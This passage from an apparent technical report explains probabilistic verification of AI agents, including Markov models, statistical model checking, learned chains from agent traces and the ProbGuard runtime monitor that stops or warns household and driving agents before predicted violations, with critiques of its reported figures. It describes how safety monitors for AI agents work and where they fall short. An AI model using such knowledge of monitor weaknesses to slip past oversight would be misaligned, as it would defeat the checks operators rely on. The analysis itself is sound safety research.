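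DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each wrote networks for three environments, and in all 18 runs the first network reached the highest possible probability. This suggests that language models have improved a lot since the 2025 experiments. The tasks differ, though, because these models could study the whole environment before writing a policy, while the earlier ones had to answer state by state.

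A further experiment required the policy to keep a reserve of fuel. In one run, after a round of corrections, the network matched the optimal actions in 98.4% of the example states but violated the requirement. The checker detected the failure, and another round of corrections fixed it. A few wrong actions in critical states can do more harm than many elsewhere, so a policy's accuracy on single decisions is a poor substitute for the probability that the whole run goes well.

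### Opponents and other agents

An MDP has one kind of open choice. In the first version of the folder MDP, the environment made the choices, and in this section the agent makes them. If the agent can choose and the server's behaviour is also unknown, the model needs both kinds of choice, which makes it a stochastic game.

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player. Value iteration takes the maximum over actions in the states of the player who wants to reach the goal, and the minimum in the opponent's states. Suppose the environment chooses the server's condition before each step, and the agent then decides whether to make an attempt or wait. Let v be the highest probability of tidying the folder that the agent can guarantee. Then

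v = min( max(0.7 + 0.25v, v), max(0.4 + 0.5v, v) ),

where the first maximum belongs to a quiet server and the second to a busy one. Value iteration starts at 0 and gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, approaching 0.8.

To guarantee a success probability of 0.8, the agent must make attempts even when the server is busy. An agent that waits for a quiet server might wait forever, so its guaranteed probability is 0. But waiting was the best policy when the server's condition changed at random, so the best policy depends on what the modeller assumes about the environment, even if the odds of each attempt stay the same.

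Sometimes the players have to act at the same time. Suppose the agent puts the only backup in one of two folders while an attacker wipes one of them. An attacker who knows that the agent always uses a particular folder will always destroy the backup, but if the agent picks a folder at random, the backup survives with probability 1/2, whatever the attacker does. As Parker explains, optimal policies in such concurrent games generally need randomness, and the checker has to solve a small game in every state at each round of value iteration.

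PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, supports both kinds of game. Its specification language, rPATL, adds groups of players to PCTL-style formulas. The query ⟨⟨agent1, agent2⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F goal ] returns the highest probability of reaching the goal that two agents can guarantee together if all other players work against them.

One agent can interfere with another without being its adversary, as when two agents share a server and one slows the other down while doing its own work. For such cases, PRISM-games can compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. There may be several equilibria, so the tool looks for one with the highest total benefit, or one that keeps the players' results as equal as possible. In a study Parker describes, a protocol for sharing energy among households had a weakness when some participants acted selfishly, and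 a simple incentive scheme reduced it.

Games take more computation than MDPs. Giaquinta and colleagues would have needed a game to separate the drone's decisions from unpredictable delays, but PRISM-games could not handle models of that size at the time. They removed the unpredictable delays, so their policies are optimal only for the delays they assumed. Games in which players see only part of the state have been studied much less, although real agents usually must act on partial information.

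## How the number of states limits the method

The folder model has three states because it records almost nothing about the folder. If it recorded 20 files separately, and each file could be untouched, in its proper place or deleted, it would have 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. Value iteration stores at least one number per state, so at eight bytes per number it would need at least about 28 gigabytes of memory.

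| Files | States | Memory for one number per state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 15 | 14 million | 115 megabytes |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 28 gigabytes |
| 25 | 850 billion | 6.8 terabytes |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 1.6 petabytes |

Researchers call this growth state-space explosion. Better hardware barely helps, since a computer with a thousand times more memory can handle only six more files. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid.

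### History as part of the state

A language model's next action depends on the conversation so far, so an exact model has to treat identical folders with different conversations as different states.

If each step is one of 25 kinds, such as five commands with five possible results each, ten steps allow 25¹⁰ histories, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Querying the language model for its next action after each history, at one second per query, would take about three million years. Real conversations contain free text, so the number of possible histories is far larger.

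A modeller can replace the history with a summary, such as the last command and the number of errors. This is exact only if the agent sees nothing more than the summary, as in the experiments by Gross and colleagues.

### Hidden information

Suppose the server is either quiet or busy for an entire run, with probability 1/2 each, and the agent doesn't know which. A harmless failure has probability 0.5 on a busy server and 0.25 on a quiet one. The probability that the server is busy is then 2/3 after one such failure, 4/5 after two, and 8/9 after three.

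These probabilities are the agent's belief, and whether another attempt is wise depends on them. A partially observable MDP is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. It can lead to infinitely many beliefs even if it has finitely many states. In this example, every further failure produces a new belief.

In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that some questions about partially observable MDPs are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine for every such model whether some policy reaches a target with a probability above a given limit. The proof applies to runs of unlimited length. With a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many histories, so a program can in principle try every policy.

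The result also doesn't rule out the narrower task of checking a fixed policy, which matters more for checking agents. If the policy uses finite memory, the modeller can add the contents of that memory to the state and get an ordinary Markov chain. The difficulty returns if the environment is an opponent who can't see the agent's memory, because the opponent's most damaging choice then depends on its own beliefs.

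### How hard the calculation is

How hard it is to solve an MDP depends on how one measures the size of the input. The problem is tractable if the input is a complete list of states and transitions. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) notes that linear programming solves it in a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the number of states, actions, and bits in the costs and probabilities. The paper calls this "not particularly comforting" because the linear-programming algorithms with proven polynomial running times were impractical for most MDPs. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) says that value iteration works much better in practice for reachability.

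A PRISM file of a page or two can describe 3.5 billion states using 20 variables, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the file. The amount of computation therefore grows exponentially with the number of interacting variables, according to *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014).

No algorithm can avoid this limit in every case. For MDPs described by variables, deciding whether the maximum probability of reaching a target exceeds a given threshold is complete for exponential time, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, such as P ≠ NP. It applies only to the worst case, however, and many practical models have a structure that a program can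 exploit.

*Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) reports stochastic games with up to about 6 million states when players take turns, about 3 million when they move simultaneously, and about 2 million when the tool looks for an equilibrium.

### Storing repeated patterns once

A decision diagram represents a function of many variables as a graph. Each inner node tests one variable, each branch corresponds to one of that variable's values, and each end point holds a result, such as a probability. If two branches continue in the same way, they lead to the same node, so the diagram stores the shared part once.

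Suppose a result depends only on how many of the 20 files are lost. After testing five files, the diagram needs to distinguish only six cases, from zero to five lost files, rather than all 243 combinations of file conditions. The whole diagram has at most 210 inner nodes but gives the right result for all 3.5 billion states. The same effect let PRISM fit the Bluetooth chains into memory.

The saving can depend heavily on the order of the tests. Suppose every file has a backup, and the diagram checks whether all backups match their originals. If it tests each original together with its backup, a few nodes per file are enough. If it tests all the originals before any backup, it has to distinguish every combination of the 20 originals' conditions, which takes about 3.5 billion nodes. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so tools use rules of thumb.

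Decision diagrams also compress a model more reliably than they compress the probabilities computed from it. The transitions of 20 files may follow one pattern while the probability of eventual failure differs from state to state. Few values are then equal and can be shared, so the probabilities can take as much memory as a plain list.

### Merging equivalent states

If all 20 files are alike, only the number the agent has deleted matters, not which ones. There are 231 ways to divide 20 identical files among three conditions, so 231 states can replace 3.5 billion.

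This kind of merging is called bisimulation. Two states may share a group if they have the same labels and if every action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same probability of moving into each group. To find the groups, a program first groups all states with the same labels. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some other group, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. Merging does not change the truth value of any PCTL formula that uses only these labels.

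Merging states loses any detail that the labels leave out. The merged folder model can't be used to answer a question about one particular file. If five files are needed and 15 are not, the model must count the two kinds separately, which gives 21 × 136 = 2,856 states. If every file has a different probability of deletion, no states can be merged. Probabilities estimated from data are almost never exactly equal, so this is a serious obstacle when they are used. The program may also have to build the large model before it can find the groups, unless the modeller notices the symmetry and writes the model with counters from the start.

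### Abstraction and refinement

An abstraction merges states that are only similar, and gives bounds instead of an exact answer. Suppose the agent from the previous section that always makes an attempt runs on a server that is equally likely to be quiet or busy after every step. Its risk of ever losing a needed file is 0.08 if the server is quiet at the start and 0.16 if it is busy. An abstraction could merge these two starting states into one.

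The simplest way is to average their probabilities. An attempt then loses a file with probability 0.075 and fails harmlessly with probability 0.375, which gives a risk of 0.12. That risk is too high for one starting state and too low for the other. Schmidt and colleagues show that averaging can also make the result of a larger model too high or too low, with no indication of how large the error is.

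A safer abstraction keeps the range of each probability across the merged states. An attempt loses a file with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1, and fails harmlessly with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. The best and worst cases within these ranges give a risk between 1/15 and 1/5, a range that contains both true values. Alternatively, the abstraction can be a stochastic game in which an opponent chooses which of the merged states the agent is in. The game's bounds are often tighter because the opponent must use all the probabilities of one original state and can't combine the most harmful ones from different states.

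If the operators allow a risk of 10%, bounds of 6.7% and 20% don't show whether a run that starts on a quiet server is within that limit. The program can then refine the abstraction by splitting the merged state, which gives a risk of 8%, within the limit. The hope is that a few well-chosen splits will be enough in a large model.

Counterexamples can show which abstract states to split. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure for vehicles and other machines whose positions vary continuously. In its example, a vehicle must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Its two coordinates and its heading are divided into ten intervals each, which gives 1,000 abstract states. The checker looks for a path through these states that violates the specification. The program then follows this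 path through the detailed system, tracking the positions the vehicle could really have reached. If none are left at some step, the path was a false alarm, and the program splits an abstract state at that point.

A pass on the abstract model guarantees a pass on the detailed system only if the abstraction covers every detailed state and every possible step between those states. If a step is missing, the check can miss a failure. Adding impossible steps can only cause false alarms. A common one is a report that a vehicle could stay in one cell forever, which arises because the abstract model omits the vehicle's movement towards the cell's edge.

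How well merging states works depends on the model. Schmidt and colleagues looked for the combinations of variable values that determine whether a property is likely to hold, and merged states that shared the same combinations. Their smallest abstractions kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. A finer method produced the best bounds and policies overall. Its bounds were tight on 10 of the 14 benchmarks, but its policies were good on only 5. A more traditional approach, which drops whole variables, left 38% of their benchmarks unchanged because every variable mattered somewhere in the model.

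The method currently has to solve the complete model before it can simplify it, so it doesn't help with models that are too large to solve. Some of the computations exceeded a 12-hour limit. One possible solution is to analyse a small version of a model and apply the findings to a larger one. In the experiments, this reduced the large models to less than 20% of their original size, but the resulting policies ranged from nearly optimal to the worst possible.

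### Exploring only part of the model

A checker can skip unlikely states as well as unreachable ones. It then calculates an upper bound on the probability of success by assuming that every run that enters the unexplored part succeeds, and a lower bound by assuming that every such run fails.

Suppose the program explores only three attempts by the folder agent on a quiet server. The probability of a loss by then is 0.0656, and the probability that the run is still going is 0.0156. The total probability of a loss is therefore between 0.0656 and 0.0812. If this range is too wide, the program explores the most promising states further.

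This works only if a small fraction of the histories accounts for most of the probability. Suppose the agent with 25 kinds of step has one usual choice at each point, which it takes with probability 0.9. About 93% of ten-step runs then contain at most two unusual steps, and only 26,161 histories fit that description. Allowing a third unusual step covers 98.7% of runs with about 1.7 million histories, out of 9.5 × 10¹³ in total. But if all 25 kinds are equally likely, covering 93% of the probability requires 93% of the histories.

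Even in the good case, the upper bound on the risk can't fall below the unexplored 1.3%. Verifying a limit of one failure in a thousand runs would require more exploration, and the failures may be concentrated in unusual histories.

### Splitting the system into parts

If an agent and a backup service each have 1,000 states, the combined model may have a million. Checking them separately involves only 2,000 states in total, but the agent's safety may depend on what the backup service does. The modeller must therefore state an assumption that connects the two checks.

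Suppose the assumption is that the backup service holds a current copy of every file before the agent deletes it. One check proves that this assumption fails in at most 2% of runs, whatever the agent does. A second check proves that, for any backup service, the assumption holds and a needed file is still permanently lost in at most 1% of runs. The total risk of permanently losing a needed file is therefore at most 3%, since the assumption either holds or fails in every run. This bound applies even if the failures are not independent.

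Finding the right assumption is difficult. If it is too weak, the second check fails, and if it is too strong, the first one does. The bound can also be much higher than the true risk, because each check allows for behaviour of the other part that never occurs. In a language-model agent, this approach suits the tools and services around the model better than the model itself, because it is difficult to state a useful assumption about the model that someone could prove.

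### Estimating a probability from runs

Statistical model checking simulates many independent runs instead of listing every state. It counts how many runs violate the specification and reports the proportion with a margin of error. It needs only the current state of the current run, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of states.

The required number of runs follows from an inequality that Masashi Okamoto proved for proportions in 1959 and Wassily Hoeffding generalised. If ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it, it is enough to take

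n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same for three states and for 3.5 billion. But reducing the error to 0.001 raises the number of runs to about 1.8 million.

Such a result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The 95% refers to the procedure, meaning that if many people repeated the whole experiment, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the more efficient Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the distribution of the number of failures. It needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

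An agent with failure probability p completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so if no run fails, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred runs without a failure establish a limit of about 3%, and a thousand about 0.3%. To show that an agent fails at most once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

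Peper and colleagues use the exact form of this rule to show that a vehicle leaves a cell of their grid within ten steps. All 100 of their simulated vehicles did so, and they conclude with 90% confidence that at least 79% of vehicles do. The correct figure is 97.7%, so their result is too cautious. They seem to have used the number of steps (10) in the formula instead of the number of runs (100).

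Other mistakes make results look more precise than they are. The textbook formula for a margin of error gives zero if no run fails, however few runs there were. Another common procedure adds runs until the interval looks narrow enough. It tends to stop when the sample happens to look uniform, so the interval misses the true value more often than stated. Budde and colleagues surveyed existing tools. Of the ten that let users specify the error in a probability, only two by default used a method with a proven guarantee.

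Averages are riskier to estimate from sampled runs than probabilities. In one example, a rare outcome with a very large value determines the average. With 500 runs per experiment, the usual 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. An outcome with a probability of 1/1,000 has the same chance of appearing at least once in 500 runs. Estimating the average damage an agent causes presents the same problem if the agent usually causes none but occasionally deletes an entire archive.

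If the operators only need to know whether the risk is above or below 5%, they can use a sequential test, which stops once the evidence for one answer is strong enough. The test often needs fewer runs, but they must accept that it may give the wrong answer when the true risk is within some range around 5%.

For runs of unlimited length, the simulator also needs a way to determine when it can stop. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that has so far always landed tails. If heads has any chance at all, the probability that it eventually appears is 1; otherwise, it is 0. No finite number of tails can distinguish these cases without further information, such as which outcomes are possible or how small a nonzero probability can be. Many tools avoid the problem by limiting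 the number of steps.

### Choices that a simulator cannot sample

To simulate a run, a program needs a probability for everything that happens. An MDP doesn't assign probabilities to its nondeterministic choices, so someone has to select a policy before the simulation starts. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many tools silently pick among the options at random.

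In the original folder MDP, where the environment chooses the server's condition before each attempt, such a tool would estimate a risk of 0.12, but the worst-case risk is 0.2. If the limit were 0.15, the tool would pass the agent, and more runs would not correct the mistake.

A better method samples policies as well as runs. It represents each policy by a random number. When a run reaches a choice, the program puts this number and the current state into a hash function, which scrambles them into a new number that determines the action. The same policy number and state always give the same action, so the program can follow a complete policy without storing a table of its decisions.

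*Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that the computation needed then depends on how common near-worst policies are, and they can be extremely rare. If an agent has two options in each of 40 states and only one combination of choices causes a disaster, a random policy has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it. D'Argenio and colleagues represent policies with 32-bit numbers, which can distinguish only about 4.3 billion of them. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (2017) suggests that sampling from a class of less powerful policies can work better if harmful policies are more common there, even if that class excludes the worst ones.

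Sampling policies can show that a system is unsafe but cannot prove it safe under every policy, because an unsampled policy may be worse. If a sampled policy loses files in 18% of runs, the worst-case probability of losing files is at least 18%, within the margin of error.

A program can get both upper and lower bounds by estimating the probabilities of each action's outcomes in every state and then solving the resulting MDP with value iteration. Kueffner and colleagues improved this approach with statistical bounds that stay valid after every new sample, so the program can check its progress continually and direct further runs to the states that matter most. Their method needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the earlier sound method. But the program has to store the parts of the model it has visited, so it loses the constant memory use that made simulation attractive. They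 tested the method on benchmarks of moderate size, with a limit of two minutes per run.

### Rare failures

Suppose an agent causes a disaster in one run out of a million. Estimating this rate to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 million ordinary runs, because the disaster doesn't happen in nearly all of them.

Importance splitting reduces the number of runs needed by dividing the path to the disaster into stages. For a file agent, these might be opening the wrong folder, selecting a needed file and issuing the delete command. The program simulates runs until some reach the first stage, saves their states, and starts many new runs from there. It repeats this at each stage and multiplies the proportions of runs that reached the next one. If there are six stages and one run in ten reaches each successive stage, the estimated probability of the disaster is 0.1⁶, or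 one in a million. In the ideal case, about 125,000 partial runs give the same precision as the 380 million full runs.

The method depends on a function that measures how close a state is to the disaster. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) shows that a plausible measure can easily miss important information. In its example, a system fails only if its backup power supply breaks down before the mains does. The shortest route to failure requires the backup to break down twice, close to the earliest possible times, while the mains lasts as long as it can. Two states with the same working parts can therefore differ greatly in danger, depending on the time left on each part. Dengler and colleagues improve the estimates by redrawing the remaining times during a run, within the limits set by the time already elapsed, and by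 ending runs that can no longer fail before the deadline.

For a language-model agent, the tester would need to know which conversations tend to lead to failure, and would have to save and restore the files, the tools and the conversation at every stage. If failures arise from conversations the tester didn't expect, the stages direct the simulation toward the wrong ones.

### Runs that call a language model

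Simulation is fast when each step takes a few microseconds. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (July 2026), Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues measured what happens when one step requires a language model. They used a classic simulation of segregation, in which agents from two groups live on a 20 × 20 grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In the modified version, one agent used a language model to classify its neighbours from short descriptions, while the others kept the original rule.

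Twenty simulations took about 2 seconds with the original rule and 8,917 seconds, or almost two and a half hours, with the language model. Each simulation called the model 61 times, at about 7.3 seconds per call. The model was small, with four billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own machine. Two even smaller models had failed simple preliminary tests, either by misclassifying a description or by never finishing an answer.

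The researchers found no difference between the two versions in the share of satisfied agents, but their test was very unlikely to detect one. The modified agent was one of about 320, so whether it was satisfied changed the share by only 0.3 percentage points, while the confidence intervals were up to 10 points wide.

Twenty runs were enough for those intervals because the share varied little from run to run. The stated 95% confidence is not guaranteed, however, because Budde and colleagues list the statistical tool used, MultiVeStA, among those that stop when the interval looks narrow enough. Whether an agent fails is a yes-or-no outcome, which varies much more than the share did. At the same speed of about 446 seconds per run, the 18,445 runs from Hoeffding's bound would take 95 days, and the 9,701 runs for a Clopper–Pearson interval would take about 50 days. The runs are independent, so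 a hundred machines could finish either set within a day, but a new prompt or a new version of the language model would need a new set.

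## Models learned from recorded agent runs

Most environments where language-model agents work, such as a company's file server, have no model with known probabilities, so researchers usually learn a model from traces. They run the agent many times, reduce each recorded step to a few facts, count how often one combination of facts follows another, and convert the counts into the probabilities of a Markov chain. Like the first folder model, the chain describes agent and environment together, so PRISM or Storm can check it directly.

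### From traces to a Markov chain

*ProbGuard*, first released in 2025 as Pro2Guard, builds its models this way. In one example from 2025, a household robot must never run a microwave with a fork inside. A full description of the kitchen would include the position of every object, but this rule depends only on whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. Predicate abstraction replaces each detailed state with the answers to such yes-or-no questions. With n questions there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, so this example has at most four. An expert chooses the questions and rules out impossible transitions, such as one from a car crash to a safe arrival.

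In the learned chain for this task, the probability of an accident is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. A monitor that detects that state can act before anyone turns the microwave on.

Suppose the folder agent's operators record 150 runs on a quiet server, with 200 attempts in total. The agent tidies the folder in 140 attempts, fails harmlessly in 50 and deletes a needed file in 10. Dividing by 200 gives the same probabilities as before, 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, so the risk that a run ends with a needed file deleted is 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

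This equals 10/150, the share of recorded runs that lost a file. If every trace continues to the end of its run, a chain built from raw frequencies always gives the observed share of failures as the risk at the start, so counting failures is enough to find that number. The chain is more useful for other questions, such as how high the risk is halfway through a run, or how it would change if engineers improved a single step.

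Raw frequencies can miss dangerous transitions that don't appear in the traces. Suppose the traces contain 20 steps that begin with the fork inside and the microwave off. In 14 of them nothing changes, and in the other 6 the robot takes the fork out. It never turns the microwave on, so the chain gives that transition a probability of 0, and an accident looks impossible from this state.

Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a constant α, usually 1, to the count of every possible transition:

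P̂(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + α) / (n(s) + kα).

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded steps from s to s′, n(s) is the total number of recorded steps from s, and k is the number of states that could follow s. The three probabilities become 15/23, 7/23 and 1/23. If the robot never puts the fork back after taking it out, the risk from this state is 1/8. With ten times as many steps in the same proportions, the risk is 1/62. The traces contain no accident in either case, so both risks come entirely from the added constant. A high risk in a rarely visited state may therefore be due only to a lack of data.

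The added counts act as prior knowledge worth one imaginary observation per transition, and real prior knowledge can replace them. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that estimates unknown probabilities from logs, data collected during operation and expert judgement. In its example, a robot arm helps a person put on a coat. Engineers test how often the arm succeeds in picking the coat up from its peg. A first model uses this rate to calculate the chance of success within 90 seconds, and a second model, which covers the whole dressing process, uses the result.

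### A monitor for household robots

*ProbGuard* uses PRISM to calculate the probability that a violation will follow from each abstract state. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if the risk is too high. The 2025 version set a maximum risk, and the 2026 version sets a minimum chance of staying safe, so a threshold of 0.3 in the older version corresponds to 0.7 in the newer one. All thresholds below are maximum risks.

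In "stop" mode, the monitor responds by ending the run. In "reflect" mode, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt containing the rule at stake, the current state and the transition that causes concern, and the agent plans again. The developers tested both modes on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and learned each chain from 30 traces.

| Response | Maximum risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs as a share of the two |
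|---|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% | 41% |
| stop | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 20% |
| stop | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 20% |
| stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 34% |
| stop | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 37% |
| reflect | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 23% |

The agent completed 47.74% of tasks in reflect mode, compared with 59.38% at baseline. According to the paper's summary, reflect mode retained "80.4% of the baseline task completion", which is the ratio of these two rates, not the share of tasks completed.

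The strictest setting reduced unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, mainly by stopping most runs. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed percentages add up to 100%, so each run apparently counts as one or the other. With the strictest setting, about 87% of runs were neither. Stopping a random 87% of runs before anything happened would have reduced unsafe runs to about 5.3%. The monitor does better because it halves the unsafe share among the runs that continue, as the last column shows. Reflect mode achieves nearly the same share and lets far more runs finish, so its result is more convincing.

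Reflect mode also changes the system that the chain describes. The developers recorded the traces without a monitor, and an agent that has just read a warning may behave differently. The calculated risks are therefore less reliable after the first warning.

Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour from reflect mode, but note that it comes from a single study of household agents and that the guarantees of such monitors cover only single steps or short horizons. They give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest certainty rating.

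### Early warnings in driving

The developers also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and does not use a language model. In 2025 they reported that it predicted 100% of traffic violations and collisions, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The 2026 version also reports false alarms on safe drives, which make the 2025 result less impressive. The table shows the average warning time in the two collision scenarios.

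| Maximum risk | Warning before collision, left turn | Warning before collision, other scenario | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.34 seconds | 12.57 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 1.76 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 30% | 23.87 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The 38.66 seconds come from a setting that also raises an alarm on every safe drive. This happens because the learned chains assign a high collision risk even to a slow car with nothing in its way. In the left-turn scenario, that risk is 47.15%, and it rises to 56.78% when a vehicle with priority is ahead. In the 2025 paper's list of states for the collision scenario, every state before the end of the run has a risk above 30%. With a 30% threshold, the alarm therefore sounds from the first moment and can't miss a collision, just like an alarm that is always on.

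The setting without false alarms is a fairer test. It gave some warning in all seven scenarios. In one, the warning came 15.84 seconds before the car broke the rule on yellow lights. In two others, the warnings came 0.34 and 0.01 seconds ahead. The 0.01-second warning is useless because the calculation itself takes about 0.1 seconds.

REDriver, an earlier monitor, measures how close a car's speed and distances are to breaking a rule. In three scenarios, REDriver at its strictest setting warned earlier than *ProbGuard* did without false alarms. It warned later in two scenarios and at the same time in two others. This comparison can't show which monitor is better without REDriver's false-alarm rate.

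### How many traces a guarantee needs

A PAC guarantee for a learned chain limits the error in the probabilities calculated from it. *ProbGuard* takes its guarantee from an earlier theorem, which requires the number n of recorded steps from each state to satisfy

n ≥ (1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [ ¼ − ( |½ − p| − ⅔ε )² ].

As before, ε is the permitted error. Each state's share of the permitted chance of exceeding it is δ′. The estimated probability of a transition is p, and the condition must hold for every transition from the state. B measures how strongly small errors in the transition probabilities can affect the final result.

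In the folder chain, each attempt ends the run with probability 0.75, so B is 1/0.75 = 4/3. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the operators would need about 33,700 recorded attempts, or about 25,000 runs. Estimating one probability by simulation takes fewer runs, but this guarantee covers every reachability question about the chain at once.

B grows when a system rarely changes state. Suppose a car stays in its current abstract state with probability 0.9998 at each step, crashes with probability 0.0001 and arrives with probability 0.0001. Its risk of crashing before it arrives is 1/2. If the learned chain has the right arrival probability but puts the crash probability at 0.00005, an error of only 0.00005, it gives a risk of 1/3, which is about 17 percentage points too low.

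In the driving experiments, B was between ten million and a hundred million, which makes the bound unusable. For the household tasks, B was between 1 and 481, and the bound required 530 to 100,000 traces, even with a permitted error of 0.1.

For driving, the developers therefore used raw frequencies and a weaker theorem that covers a single property, which reduced the number of traces required to between 185 and 1,016. The lower figure equals the number given by Hoeffding's formula for simulation at an error of 0.1, because the chain's risk at the start equals the observed share of failures. But the weaker theorem covers only that initial risk, while the monitor acts on the risk in the agent's current state.

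The experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario, which by the same formula is enough to estimate a single probability only to within about 25 percentage points with 95% confidence. The developers acknowledge that this is far fewer than the bound requires and say they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful with little data, not to certify the models.

The 2026 paper also departs from the theorem in two ways. First, its main formula uses the transition whose probability is furthest from ½, but the theorem requires the most demanding transition, which is usually the one closest to ½. For the folder chain with a permitted error of 0.1, this reduces the requirement by more than half. The proof in the appendix uses the correct version. Second, the paper sets the smoothing constant to 1 everywhere, while the theorem uses a separate constant for each state, chosen so that smoothing adds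 at most a tenth to the statistical error (hence the factor 1.1). With few traces, a constant of 1 can add more than a tenth.

Even with enough traces, the guarantee holds only if the possible transitions are known and the runs are independent samples of the behaviour being modelled. The household agent ran at temperature zero, so repeated runs of one task may have been nearly identical rather than independent.

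Hidden differences between tasks cause a similar problem. Suppose the folder agent succeeds in 14 of 15 runs on average. If all folders are equally difficult, the probability that it succeeds five times in a row on the same folder is (14/15)⁵, or 71%. If instead one folder in 15 always goes wrong and the others never do, that probability is 93%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves in general that hidden variation can only raise the chance that all repeated runs succeed and lower the chance that at least one does. A large gap between the observed rate and the calculated one is therefore a sign that the runs do not come from a single chain.

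Finally, the system must be a Markov chain over the chosen facts. *ProbGuard* acknowledges that the PAC guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of facts.

### Testing whether the past matters

A learned chain can be right about the start of a run and wrong about everything after it. Suppose the folder agent becomes more careless after a failure, and the operators sort their 200 attempts accordingly:

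| | tidied | failed harmlessly | lost a file | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first attempts | 105 | 40 | 5 | 150 |
| later attempts | 35 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| all attempts | 140 | 50 | 10 | 200 |

The usual chain, in the bottom row, gives the *working* state a risk of 1/15 whether or not an attempt has already failed. This is correct at the start of a run. But of the 40 runs whose first attempt failed harmlessly, 5 (12.5%) went on to lose a file. A monitor that relies on the chain would underestimate the risk by almost half after such a failure, when a warning matters most.

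*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes TraceToChain, a program that tests for this kind of problem. It automatically groups the recorded steps by features such as tool type, error code and whether the step is a retry. It then counts transitions, applies Laplace smoothing and runs two tests on the resulting chain.

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare the chain with a more complicated one in which the next state depends on the last two states. AIC favors models that fit the data but adds a two-point penalty for each additional probability. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how long successful runs take in the chain and in the traces.

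Both tests are necessary. For chains learned from 15 sets of artificial traces with a longer memory, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none and the AIC rejected all. The program correctly accepted all 30 chains learned from traces without such memory.

Passing an AIC comparison is still weak evidence for a simple chain when there are few traces. For the 200 folder attempts, separating first attempts from later ones improves the fit by 3.6 points, but the penalty for the two additional probabilities is 4 points. The simple chain therefore has the better AIC, although the risk after a failure is nearly twice what that chain gives. With ten times as many attempts in the same proportions, the improvement is 36 points and the penalty is still 4, so the simple chain has a clearly worse AIC.

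In its main experiment, TraceToChain learned chains for seven artificial agent frameworks from 200 traces each and predicted what fraction of 200 further runs would succeed within any given number of steps. The largest error was 0.053 and the median was 0.048. Sampling alone could produce differences of this size between two sets of 200 runs, so the predictions were about as accurate as they could be. An error of five percentage points is still too large for a safety limit of 5%.

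These traces came from known Markov chains with some noise added. The experiment shows that the program can recover a chain where one exists, but not whether real agents behave like one. The program has not been tested on raw traces from SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, or τ-bench, where they handle customer requests, because it needs consistent data about each step.

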